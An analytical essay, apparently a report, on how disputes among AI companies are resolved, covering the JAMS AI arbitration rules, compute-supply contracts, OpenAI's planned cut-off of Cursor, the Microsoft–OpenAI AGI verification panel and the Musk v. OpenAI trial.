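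The parties can also choose an arbitrator who understands how companies train models, while a court assigns whichever judge is available. The New York Convention makes arbitral awards easier to enforce abroad than court judgments.

In return, the parties give up most of their chance to appeal, and under both companies' terms a single person decides the case. These limits matter little in a dispute over an unpaid bill, but much more if the contract covers the model on which a customer has built its whole product.

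Private awards also create no public precedent. Both companies forbid customers to use their services to develop competing models, but it isn't always clear which models compete. A customer that trains a small model for its own coding tool may want to know how arbitrators have read the clause. If ten earlier customers have arbitrated the question in private, this customer probably can't read the awards, while the developer took part in all ten cases and knows which arguments worked.

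An arbitration clause doesn't protect a developer from people who never signed it. A novelist who believes that a company trained a model on her books usually has no contract with the company, so she can sue in court and ask for the training data. Arbitrators can usually only ask outsiders for evidence. Under the JAMS rules, they can issue subpoenas as far as the law allows, which might get server records from a cloud company.

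### How the JAMS rules for AI disputes work

JAMS published special rules for AI disputes in April 2024 and revised them that June. White & Case's *JAMS unveils new arbitration rules for artificial intelligence disputes* calls them the first of their kind from any dispute resolution provider. They cover any "machine-based system capable of completing tasks that would otherwise require cognition", a broad definition that arguably includes simple devices such as pocket calculators. Wolters Kluwer's *JAMS Publishes Artificial Intelligence Arbitration Rules, but Are They Fit for Purpose?* points out that they match JAMS's ordinary Comprehensive Rules in many respects. Anthropic's terms name the Comprehensive Rules, so the AI rules apply to a dispute between Anthropic and a customer only if both sides agree to them.

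Suppose Alder and Birch have agreed to the AI rules, and Alder claims that Birch trained a new model on the disputed model's answers. Alder can first ask for emergency relief. JAMS (2024) usually appoints an emergency arbitrator within 24 hours, and the arbitrator sets a timetable within about two business days. But Alder has to notify Birch or explain how it tried to, so if it needs to act without warning Birch, it should still go to a judge. The rules expressly allow either party to seek interim measures from a court without giving up the arbitration.

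JAMS then helps the parties agree on an arbitrator. If they can't agree, it sends them a list of at least five candidates, all with suitable technical experience if such people are available. Each side may strike two names and ranks the rest, and the candidate with the best combined ranking gets the case. For a panel of three, the list has at least ten names and each side may strike three.

A protective order applies automatically unless the parties agree on a different one. The order, which JAMS drafted in April 2024, lets a party label material "Confidential" or "Highly Confidential". Birch's managers and employees may see Confidential material if they need it for the case. Highly Confidential material, which includes trade secrets, goes only to Birch's outside lawyers and experts, and the experts must first sign a promise to obey the order. If another court demands the material, whoever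 received it must tell the owner, who has 14 days to say whether it will seek protection there. At the end of the case, each party has seven days to confirm that it has returned or destroyed everything, including summaries, according to Practical Law's *JAMS AI Arbitration Rules and Protective Order*.

This partly solves Alder's problem of having to reveal how it detects copying. Birch's lawyers and experts would learn the method, but not the engineers who could use it to hide the next copy. But those engineers are probably also the people best able to explain a false alarm, and Birch would have to defend itself without their help.

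Birch only has to let one or more experts inspect its model and training data in a secure environment that Birch sets up, and the experts can't take anything away. If both parties ask, the arbitrator chooses the experts, looking first at a list that JAMS keeps. The parties split the cost equally unless the arbitrator decides otherwise. Experts chosen this way write a report that answers the arbitrator's questions, and they can testify at the hearing.

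This arrangement is weak because Birch controls the room. An expert might find no trace of copying in the model on the screen and still not know whether Birch's customers use the same model. The expert could check by putting the same questions to the model in the room and to Birch's public service and comparing the answers. The arbitrator could also order Birch to produce records of when it trained the model.

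US courts can restrict access in similar ways, and lawyers often negotiate such restrictions during a lawsuit. Under the JAMS rules, the restrictions are in place from the start and the expert examines the data where it is kept, whereas in the case Goodwin describes, the data went to OpenAI's opponent. The JAMS rules are therefore an advantage for a company whose main asset is a file that anyone can copy, though a smaller one than the contrast between a "public" court and a "private" arbitration suggests.

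The same rules that protect secrets can make copying harder to prove. Each side may normally question only one of the other's witnesses before the hearing, and document requests must concern matters directly relevant to the case. A party doesn't have to search its backup servers unless the other side shows a compelling need. This saves money in most business disputes, but a backup server is an obvious place for Birch to have kept a copy of the weights, and Alder would need some evidence of a hidden copy before it could have those servers searched.

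The timetable is short. After a first procedural meeting, the parties have up to 75 days to collect evidence from witnesses and up to 105 days for expert evidence. The hearing starts within 60 days of the end of the 75-day period, and the award follows within 30 days of the hearing's end. With a one-week hearing, the process takes a little under six months from the first meeting, unless the arbitrator extends it for good cause. Goodwin puts the average for a civil case in the US federal courts at nearly three years. Even this timetable would be too slow without interim measures in the earlier example of a growing lead.

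The award must give brief reasons, and the parties and their lawyers must keep it secret except where they need to disclose it to enforce or challenge it in court, or where the law requires disclosure. By contrast, the Comprehensive Rules bind only JAMS and the arbitrator to secrecy, according to JAMS's *Dispute Resolution in the AI Age*. A customer in a dispute with Anthropic might therefore be able to discuss parts of the case that its contract's confidentiality clause doesn't cover. The parties can appeal within JAMS if they all agree in writing. They would do best to agree before a dispute arises, because a party that has just won has no reason to risk its award.

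### Data centres and the supply of compute

Losses are often easier to calculate in disputes over computing power. Suppose Cedar promises Alder the use of 10,000 chips from 1 March at $2 per chip per hour, but the data centre opens 90 days late. Alder rents other chips at $3 in the meantime. It pays an extra $1 for each of 21.6 million chip-hours, or $21.6 million in total, which an arbitrator can work out from the invoices.

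If no other chips are available, Alder's loss is a model that comes out three months late. That loss is much harder to measure, and a contract that excludes lost profits may rule out most of the claim. The parties can avoid the problem by agreeing in advance on a fixed sum for each day of delay, as builders and their clients often do. An arbitrator then only has to decide how many days late Cedar was and whether the delay was its fault.

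Fault can be hard to establish because a data centre depends on a builder, a power company and a chip supplier, each of which may have a separate contract. Cedar could lose to Alder before one tribunal, which blames the power supply, and then lose to the power company before another, which blames Cedar's builder. JAMS can combine arbitrations that raise the same questions, even if the parties differ, but only if all of them are before JAMS. Companies that want a single decision on fault therefore have reason to put the same arbitration clause in every contract for the project.

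Developers pass some of the risk on to their customers. Anthropic may suspend a customer's access if a supplier cuts off something Anthropic needs to provide the service, and accepts no liability for the suspension. A dispute between Anthropic and a data-centre company could interrupt the work of many businesses that have no contract with the data-centre company and little claim against Anthropic. OpenAI's 2025 agreement excuses both sides for failures caused by events beyond their reasonable control, including government action and power failures, though customers must still pay their bills.

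Arbitral institutions tend to sort their cases by industry, and they would usually class a dispute over a late data centre as construction. Their published totals are therefore little help in counting disputes about AI. Most of the cases are also private, so it is hard to check Freshfields' forecast of more arbitrations over data centres and chip plants.

### OpenAI and Cursor

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would use a contract right to cut off a major customer, the maker of Cursor. Cursor is a tool that helps programmers write code with models from several developers. In June its maker had agreed to be bought for $60 billion in shares by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns the AI developer xAI. The journalists Shah and Kalia reported that SpaceX completed the purchase in August.

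On 28 August OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to end its contract to supply models to Cursor. The custom agreement gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control, meaning a takeover of the company. OpenAI proposed to stop the service on 12 November, 76 days later, which it described as the longest notice the contract allowed. Cursor could choose an earlier date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. Until the service ended, Cursor would not get OpenAI's future models, including the forthcoming Astra.

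OpenAI's complaint was about Musk's other companies, and it did not accuse Cursor of breaking the contract. It wrote that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI therefore could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to the terms.

If the contract works as OpenAI describes it, OpenAI didn't have to prove any of these accusations. An arbitrator would have had to decide only whether the sale counted as a change of control and whether OpenAI had given notice in time. SpaceX might also have argued that OpenAI was cancelling in bad faith, to weaken a competitor. The suspicion had some basis, since OpenAI has its own coding tool, Codex, and IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), a market research firm's analysis, concludes that the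 withdrawal strengthened it. But a company can have both a commercial motive and a valid right to cancel. IDC also notes that programmers could still use OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts, which would have reduced the harm.

OpenAI temporarily extended Cursor's access past the planned cut-off on 12 November, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, according to the news report *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, kept its access to OpenAI's models and gained access to Astra. In return, OpenAI got stronger protections over the use of its models and their answers. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

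Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the press reports of the settlement mention a court, an arbitrator or an expert. A confidential arbitration could have gone unreported, but the companies might have had good reasons not to want one. OpenAI controlled the models and, by its own account, had a clear right to stop supplying them, so a ruling could have done little to improve its position. SpaceX needed access within 76 days, and after that only an interim order could have kept the service running while a tribunal heard the case.

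A ruling would also not have addressed OpenAI's stated worry, which was that SpaceX would break its promises later, once it had access to more capable models. An arbitrator could have decided whether OpenAI was allowed to cancel, but would not normally have had the power to write new safeguards into the contract. The companies added safeguards themselves 96 days after the announcement.

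## Microsoft and OpenAI: an expert panel to decide whether general intelligence had been reached

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest outside investor, agreed that a panel of independent experts would help decide whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most jobs better than people. The agreement applied expert determination to the abilities of an AI system, and billions of dollars depended on the result. The companies dropped the arrangement six months later, and there is no public sign that the panel ever received a case.

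### A licence that ended with AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and received a licence to commercialize its technology. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the limit on this licence to OpenAI's announcement that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's early contracts gave it no rights to OpenAI's technology after artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), which covers testimony by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against both companies. The lawsuit was dismissed in May 2026 (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

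It was up to OpenAI to decide whether it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). GeekWire, a technology news site that went through more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, reports that Microsoft would have lost access to future models if OpenAI's board had declared AGI. This fitted OpenAI's structure at the time, in which a nonprofit controlled the company and investors could earn only a limited profit.

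The 2019 contract became public at the trial. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to the news item *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as a requirement that the systems generate about $100 billion in returns for early investors. In the version Willison quotes, the systems needed only "the ability to generate" those profits. That version is harder to verify because it relies on a forecast, whereas an accountant can check profits a company has already made.

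If the reports are right, the financial test protected Microsoft, because the board could not have ended the licence until OpenAI's systems were at least able to earn what the company owed its early investors. Microsoft was aiming for a $92 billion return on about $13 billion of investment, according to planning documents from early 2023 described in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

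### What each side could do to the other

Microsoft had much more at risk than its investment in OpenAI. GeekWire reported from the trial that Microsoft executive Michael Wetter testified that the company's total spending related to OpenAI, including data centres and hosting, would pass $100 billion by June 2026. Microsoft had earned about $9.5 billion in direct revenue from the partnership by March 2025. If it had lost access to future models, it would have had to build its own or buy them from a competitor.

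Declaring AGI would have freed OpenAI to sell its best technology without Microsoft. It would also have angered Microsoft, which supplied much of OpenAI's computing power, and probably led to a lawsuit over whether AGI had been reached. Threatening to declare AGI may have been more useful to OpenAI than doing so. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Microsoft rift hinges on how smart AI can get* reports that in 2025 OpenAI's leaders believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Nadella doubted that anyone could reach it.

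Microsoft could also put pressure on OpenAI, because the 2019 deal let it veto major decisions, including changes to OpenAI's structure. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a public purpose as well as profit. A funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on completing this change by the end of the year. According to press reports summarized in The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, Microsoft withheld its approval because it wanted the AGI clause removed. Wetter testified that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval, but that does not rule out a delay.

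OpenAI was short of time, and Microsoft faced a clause that could end its access to OpenAI's future models. On 11 September 2025 they signed a memorandum, which Microsoft described as non-binding, and gave themselves 45 days to finish the contract. They announced the contract on 28 October.

### The agreement of October 2025

OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) published the same summary of the agreement. Under one new term, OpenAI would still be the one to declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The summary describes no way for Microsoft or the panel to start this process. Microsoft would have had little reason to start it, since verification could only reduce its rights.

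The second term extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI, so Microsoft would keep what it needed to run its products even if the panel agreed with OpenAI. These rights came "with appropriate safety guardrails", but the summary doesn't specify who would decide what was appropriate. If OpenAI had withheld a model on safety grounds, that could have led to a dispute that the panel had no obvious power to settle.

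Microsoft's research rights, which gave it access to OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models, would end sooner. They would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. According to the summary, research includes models meant only for research or internal use, but not weights, model designs or the code for running and adjusting models, and Microsoft keeps its rights to those.

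Lockwood, in his notes on the agreement, asks whether Microsoft therefore had rights to both kinds of technology, on different terms. That is the most natural reading, but the summary doesn't make clear whether Microsoft would lose access to the weights of a powerful model that OpenAI trained and used only for its own research when the panel verified AGI. Such a model counts as research, but weights in general do not.

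OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, though it would spread the payments over a longer period. Until AGI was reached, Microsoft's licence remained exclusive, and only Azure, its cloud service, could host the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.

Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to "compute thresholds", which the companies described as far larger than the systems then used to train leading models. Microsoft supported the restructuring and received about 27 per cent of the new company. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

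The table compares these terms with the ones that replaced them in April 2026.

| | October 2025, if the panel verified AGI | October 2025, without verification | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights to models and products | Through 2032 | Through 2032 | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive licence | Ends | Continues | Ends at once |
| Rights to research methods | End | Through 2030 | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Ends, with payments spread over time | Continues, with no published end date | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

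The published summary is imprecise about the trigger. Exclusivity lasts "until" AGI, the compute thresholds apply until OpenAI declares AGI, and the revenue share lasts until the panel verifies it. These differences could have mattered a great deal if the panel had taken a year to decide or had rejected the declaration. The contract may be more precise.

### What the companies never published

The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* notes that the companies did not reveal who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or how they defined AGI. The companies' summary also gives no standard of proof, timetable or procedure. Outsiders can't tell whether the experts would have tested the model themselves, whether Microsoft could have argued against OpenAI, or whether either company could have challenged the result.

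The panel's decision could have depended on the standard of proof. Suppose every expert on the panel thought there was a 60 per cent chance that a system met the definition of AGI. The panel would verify OpenAI's declaration if the contract required only that AGI be more likely than not, but would probably refuse if it required clear evidence. If the panel only had to check whether OpenAI's board had acted reasonably, it might approve the declaration even if most of the experts disagreed with it.

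A long review could also have cost OpenAI money. If it owed Microsoft $500 million a month, to take an invented figure, a six-month review would have cost it $3 billion unless a positive decision applied from the date of the declaration. If OpenAI could try again after a rejection, Microsoft would have had less protection than it appeared to. If each attempt had a 20 per cent chance of approval and went to a new panel that ignored the earlier decisions, OpenAI would have had a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts.

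The definition of AGI was a deeper problem. Expert determination works best on questions such as how many chips a supplier delivered. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* raises the questions of which people a system would have to outperform and how anyone could measure this before businesses had used the system in real work. Many jobs have no clear economic value. If the panel had tested a model on fifty office jobs and verified that it was AGI, Microsoft could have objected that nursing and construction are economically valuable too. Courts can step in if an expert answers the wrong question, so a vague definition gives the losing side a way to continue the dispute.

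The reported $100 billion test would have been easier to apply, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the October agreement kept it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't seem eager to settle the definition. *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse* reports that he said on a livestream it was more useful to aim for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 than to try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. He had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin*.

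### From a panel to fixed dates

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon, Microsoft's main competitor in cloud computing. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been reached had not changed, and that Microsoft's licence was still exclusive (OpenAI, 2026).

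Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analysis firm, reports that Microsoft hinted it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action. On 27 April, two months after the joint statement, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft announced new terms. Microsoft's licence to models and products still ran through 2032 but was no longer exclusive, and OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft one through 2030, at the same percentage but with a total cap, and these payments would be "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The companies did not publish the cap, but GeekWire cites press reports that it was $38 billion.

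The April announcements mention neither AGI nor the panel. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and GeekWire reported from the trial that the companies had removed the clause that could have cut Microsoft off.

### Did the panel make the clause tolerable?

One explanation for the October agreement is that the panel made a risky clause acceptable to Microsoft. Microsoft had reportedly wanted the clause removed, but it approved the restructuring once OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether general intelligence had been reached. TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* welcomed the panel as an outside check on OpenAI. A company is also less likely to make a weak claim if experts will examine it, so the panel has some value even before anyone uses it.

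But the same agreement guaranteed Microsoft's main rights through 2032 whatever the panel decided, and this guarantee probably reassured Microsoft more than the panel did. As an invented example, suppose all the rights at risk were worth 100 to Microsoft, and it saw a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would declare AGI. If OpenAI could decide alone, Microsoft's expected loss was 30. A panel that rejected half of all declarations would reduce this to 15. A guarantee covering rights worth 80 would reduce it to 6 without any panel. To match that, the panel would have to reject four declarations out of five, and Microsoft could still lose all the rights at risk if the panel approved one. The panel's decision still mattered even with the guarantee, because the revenue share alone was worth billions.

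The April terms fit a different explanation, that both companies preferred fixed dates and payments to any ruling. Under the October terms, verification in 2027 would have ended OpenAI's revenue share three years earlier than the April terms do, but without verification the payments could have continued long after 2030. In April, OpenAI gave up the chance of an early end in return for a cap and an end date, and Microsoft accepted those limits in return for payments that no panel could stop. Both announcements praise the "certainty" and "predictability" of the new terms, and the terms match that description.

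Avoiding a ruling may still not have been the main reason for the change. OpenAI wanted to sell through Amazon and other cloud companies, and Microsoft's exclusive rights prevented that. Once those rights were gone, the panel had much less to decide, and the companies may have removed the AGI condition only because they were already rewriting the contract. Even so, they could have kept the panel for the revenue share, but they chose a date and a cap instead. I think the second explanation is stronger, and that the panel was a compromise that let OpenAI restructure on time.

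No declaration is known to have reached the panel, so the panel's removal doesn't mean expert determination failed. Nobody learned whether the experts could have agreed on what AGI is, whether OpenAI would have let them examine its best model, or whether the losing company would have accepted their answer. It isn't public whether the companies appointed any experts.

Even with fixed dates, the April terms leave questions that might need a third party to decide. OpenAI's products must appear first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. Read literally, this would still require a product to appear first on Azure if Microsoft could support it but chose not to, which is almost certainly not what the companies meant. They have not said who would decide such a dispute.

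## Musk v. OpenAI: a court asked to undo the control of an AI company

In August 2024 Elon Musk asked a federal court in California to rule that OpenAI had betrayed the charitable purpose for which he had helped found it. He wanted the court to change who runs the company and how. He could sue without OpenAI's consent, which he would have needed for an arbitration. In May 2026 a jury and then the judge rejected his main claims because he had sued too late.

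### From donations to a lawsuit

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Musk had given it about $38 million by 2020, according to a January 2026 order by Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, published on the legal website FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for artificial general intelligence. Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, while the others leaned towards a for-profit affiliate. In September Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to the nonprofit, and Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about it. But in November Brockman wrote in his private notes that he couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they changed the structure three months later,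 "then it was a lie".

Musk left the board in February 2018 but kept paying OpenAI's rent until September 2020. In March 2019 OpenAI announced its limited-profit subsidiary, and then moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property there. The charity kept formal control of the subsidiary.

### The claims and the defence

Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust exists if a donor gives property intending the recipient to use it for a particular charitable purpose. Under the rules Gonzalez Rogers applied, a gift for a charity's general purposes doesn't create a trust, but a gift to support medical research does. Musk said he had given on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy*, donors who sue over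 the use of a gift usually have a written gift agreement. Musk instead relied on his correspondence with Altman.

Musk also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants were unfairly keeping a benefit they had received at his expense. Brockman revealed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

The third claim was that Microsoft had aided and abetted the breach through its investments. Musk had to prove that Microsoft actually knew of the breach and didn't just vaguely suspect it. His evidence included an email from early 2018 in which Microsoft's chief technology officer doubted that OpenAI's donors had meant to fund a closed, for-profit business. Microsoft could answer that OpenAI had assured it in every contract that the deal broke no obligation to others. Two fraud claims also survived the January order, but the jury didn't rule on them.

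OpenAI and its executives replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. They said Musk knew this and was suing because he had failed to get control and now owned a competitor, xAI. Their lawyers argued that he had given his money without conditions, so there was no trust to enforce. They also pointed out that the charity's stake in the company was worth roughly $200 billion, making the charity one of the richest nonprofits in the world, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

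Their other main defence was that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment, counted from when he discovered the facts or should have discovered them. The dates in Gonzalez Rogers's order show how much depended on when that period began.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Musk begins to suspect that he is being "swindled", by his own later testimony |
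| August 2018 | Altman sends him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces the subsidiary, and Musk asks Altman to make clear that he has no financial interest in it |
| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment and writes publicly that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft" |
| August 2021 | Discovery before this date makes the trust claim too late |
| August 2022 | Discovery before this date makes the unjust enrichment claim too late |
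| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion |
| August 2024 | Musk sues |

Musk said he understood what was happening only when he learned of the $10 billion deal. He argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and that its announcements had left out the important parts. Some evidence supported him. Altman had told Musk that investors "should never expect a profit", and Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told him how high the limit on profits was or disclosed that nearly all the charity's assets had moved. In January she thought a jury could reasonably believe either side.

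### What Musk wanted the court to do

If Musk had won, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to hand over as much as $150 billion to OpenAI's charitable foundation, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and dismantle the for-profit company. He changed the remedies he sought a few weeks before the trial, and the defendants complained that this disrupted their preparations, according to Daily Journal's *Judge closes Musk-OpenAI hearing, signals possible split trial ahead* (2026).

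Since the money would have gone to the foundation, OpenAI couldn't easily have ended the case by paying Musk. Jeremy Kahn, a Fortune journalist quoted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), had nevertheless expected a last-minute settlement. Most legal analysts thought Musk's case was weak, and Kahn had long assumed that suing was Musk's whole aim, whether or not he won. If Kahn was right, Musk could gain from the case without winning it, through the documents it exposed and the trouble it caused a competitor.

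A court could award part of the money sought, but removing the chief executive was all or nothing, the kind of risk that makes parties wary of a ruling. Even the full $150 billion needn't have destroyed OpenAI. It equalled about 18 per cent of the company's shares at its valuation of $852 billion at the time. If Microsoft and the other defendants had handed over existing shares instead of cash, the foundation's stake would have risen from 26 to about 44 per cent.

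### The trial and the verdict

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Gonzalez Rogers had split it into one part on liability and another on remedies. The nine jurors only advised her, and she could reject their verdict, because claims such as breach of trust belong to equity, a branch of law in which judges traditionally decide.

The jurors began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on 18 May. Less than two hours later, during a hearing on remedies, a clerk handed Judge Gonzalez Rogers a note. The jurors had unanimously found that both claims were filed too late. She immediately accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft, and said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding. She adopted the finding in a written order two days later.

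Nobody decided whether OpenAI had broken its promise, because of the order of questions on the verdict form. The time limit came first, and jurors had to skip the remaining questions on a claim if they found it late, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language analysis of the case. They therefore never said whether a charitable trust existed, whether anyone had breached it or whether Microsoft had helped. Nor did they consider OpenAI's argument that Musk had behaved too badly to deserve a remedy because he had tried to hire away its employees.

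Both sides claimed more than the jury had found. According to California Insider, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told reporters the jurors had concluded that the lawsuit was "an after-the-fact contrivance". Musk called the ruling a "calendar technicality" and said the only open question was when the defendants had stolen the charity. A finding that Musk knew of the move to a for-profit company by 2021 does not establish that the move was either proper or theft.

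Gonzalez Rogers's pretrial ruling suggests that the question of purpose was close. In March 2025 she called it "a toss-up" whether a trust existed and therefore refused Musk's request for interim measures to stop OpenAI's planned conversion, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She offered an early trial instead because of the public interest at stake.

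The judge also repeatedly stopped both sides from arguing about the dangers of AI, which concerned many of the protesters outside the courthouse, and told them that the case was about a charitable trust. A ruling for Musk might have changed who controls some of the world's most capable models, but she would have made it without deciding whether the change would make anyone safer.

### The appeal and the rest of the case

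Musk said he would appeal and called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a "fig leaf", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He couldn't appeal immediately because a party normally has to wait until the court has decided the whole case, and his competition claims were still open. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims she had dismissed, which federal procedure allows if there is no good reason to wait.

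When Mondaq's analysis appeared, she had not done so and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. The latest court filing the analysis cites is from 10 August 2026. On 26 November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that Musk had said he would appeal.

An appeal would be difficult for Musk to win. Appeal courts seldom overturn findings of fact that evidence supports, and the question of when he should have understood what OpenAI was doing is mostly one of fact. Even if he won, the court would probably send the case back for another trial rather than decide for itself what OpenAI had promised.

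In the rest of the case, Musk and xAI accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of restricting competition, for example by discouraging OpenAI's investors from funding competitors. Gonzalez Rogers has doubted these claims because competition in AI is fierce. On 1 July she appointed a mediator, R. David Proctor, and ordered each side to send someone with full authority to settle. A mediator can't impose a result, so this isn't third-party settlement. If the talks fail, Proctor will help her manage the competition claims. Musk's companies have a separate competition case against OpenAI in Texas, where the judge has set a jury trial for 15 March 2027.

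### Who may sue for a charity

Unlike a company, a charity has no shareholders who can sue its directors. In the United States, the state attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, is mainly responsible for protecting a charity's purpose. ProMarket (2024) argued that Musk was "surely the wrong person" to bring the case, because donors no longer own what they have given. It added that it was unclear whether anyone else would bring it.

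OpenAI made a similar argument to the court, but Gonzalez Rogers rejected it and concluded that Musk had standing, the legal right to bring the claim. California's supreme court decided in 1964 that people with a special interest in a charitable trust may sue alongside the attorney general, partly because it saw practical problems in leaving enforcement to one official. In 2005 a California appeal court let a donor sue UCLA's fundraising foundation over a professorship the donor had paid for. A widely used summary of American trust law, revised in 2012, now lists the person who created the trust among those who may enforce it.

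The judge decided it did not matter that Musk's money had passed through funds run by the investment firms Fidelity and Vanguard. The funds legally owned the money once he had paid it in, and they gave it to OpenAI on his advice. Other donors to American charities could use this part of her reasoning even though Musk lost, but it doesn't bind other judges, and an appeal court could reject it.

### What the attorneys general obtained

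The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, almost certainly had standing, as Understanding AI's *There may only be two people who can stop OpenAI's for-profit pivot* explained before the restructuring. They never had to prove it in court. OpenAI negotiated with them for nearly a year, and in May 2025 it gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the company. Musk's lawsuit, which was already under way, may have added to the pressure, but the talks probably mattered more because OpenAI wanted to restructure without a fight with either state.

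OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, stated that she had no objection, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. Under the terms they obtained, the foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' profits. A committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model, and OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before major changes to its governance.

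Altman and Brockman kept their posts, and the for-profit company remained. But the charity secured powers that no award of money would have given it, before investors received their new shares. The attorneys general could withhold their approval while OpenAI needed to close a funding round. By the trial, Musk was asking a judge to undo a finished restructuring.

Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, doubt that the foundation has much control in practice. They describe OpenAI as in practice "a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder". In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, but pressure from Microsoft and the employees brought him back within five days. Under the new terms the foundation can still dismiss a chief executive, but the terms can't stop employees from leaving if it does.

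The two attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks the terms. Musk, customers and members of the public aren't parties to the terms, so they would have trouble enforcing them. Delaware law also lets shareholders with at least 2 per cent of a public benefit corporation sue if its directors neglect its public purpose. The foundation and Microsoft both own enough, though Microsoft would rarely want to bring a suit that would reduce the company's profit. In practice, enforcement depends mostly on the attorneys general, who are elected, and on the foundation, whose board shares most of its members with the company's.

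### Drastic remedies and private guardians

The jury decided the case on the time limit, so it gives only indirect evidence of whether a court would restructure an AI company. In 2025 Gonzalez Rogers wrote that if Musk's donations had created a trust, the balance of fairness would "certainly tip" towards him, and Fortune (2025) understood her to be inclined to block the conversion in that case. But blocking a plan is much easier than reversing one. By 2026 employees and investors other than Microsoft owned 47 per cent of the new company, and most of them had done nothing that Musk complained about. The lawyer Lovell told California Insider that courts prefer awarding money to changing a company's structure, and that an order restructuring OpenAI was always unlikely. He was probably right, especially since a transfer of money or shares could have repaid the charity.

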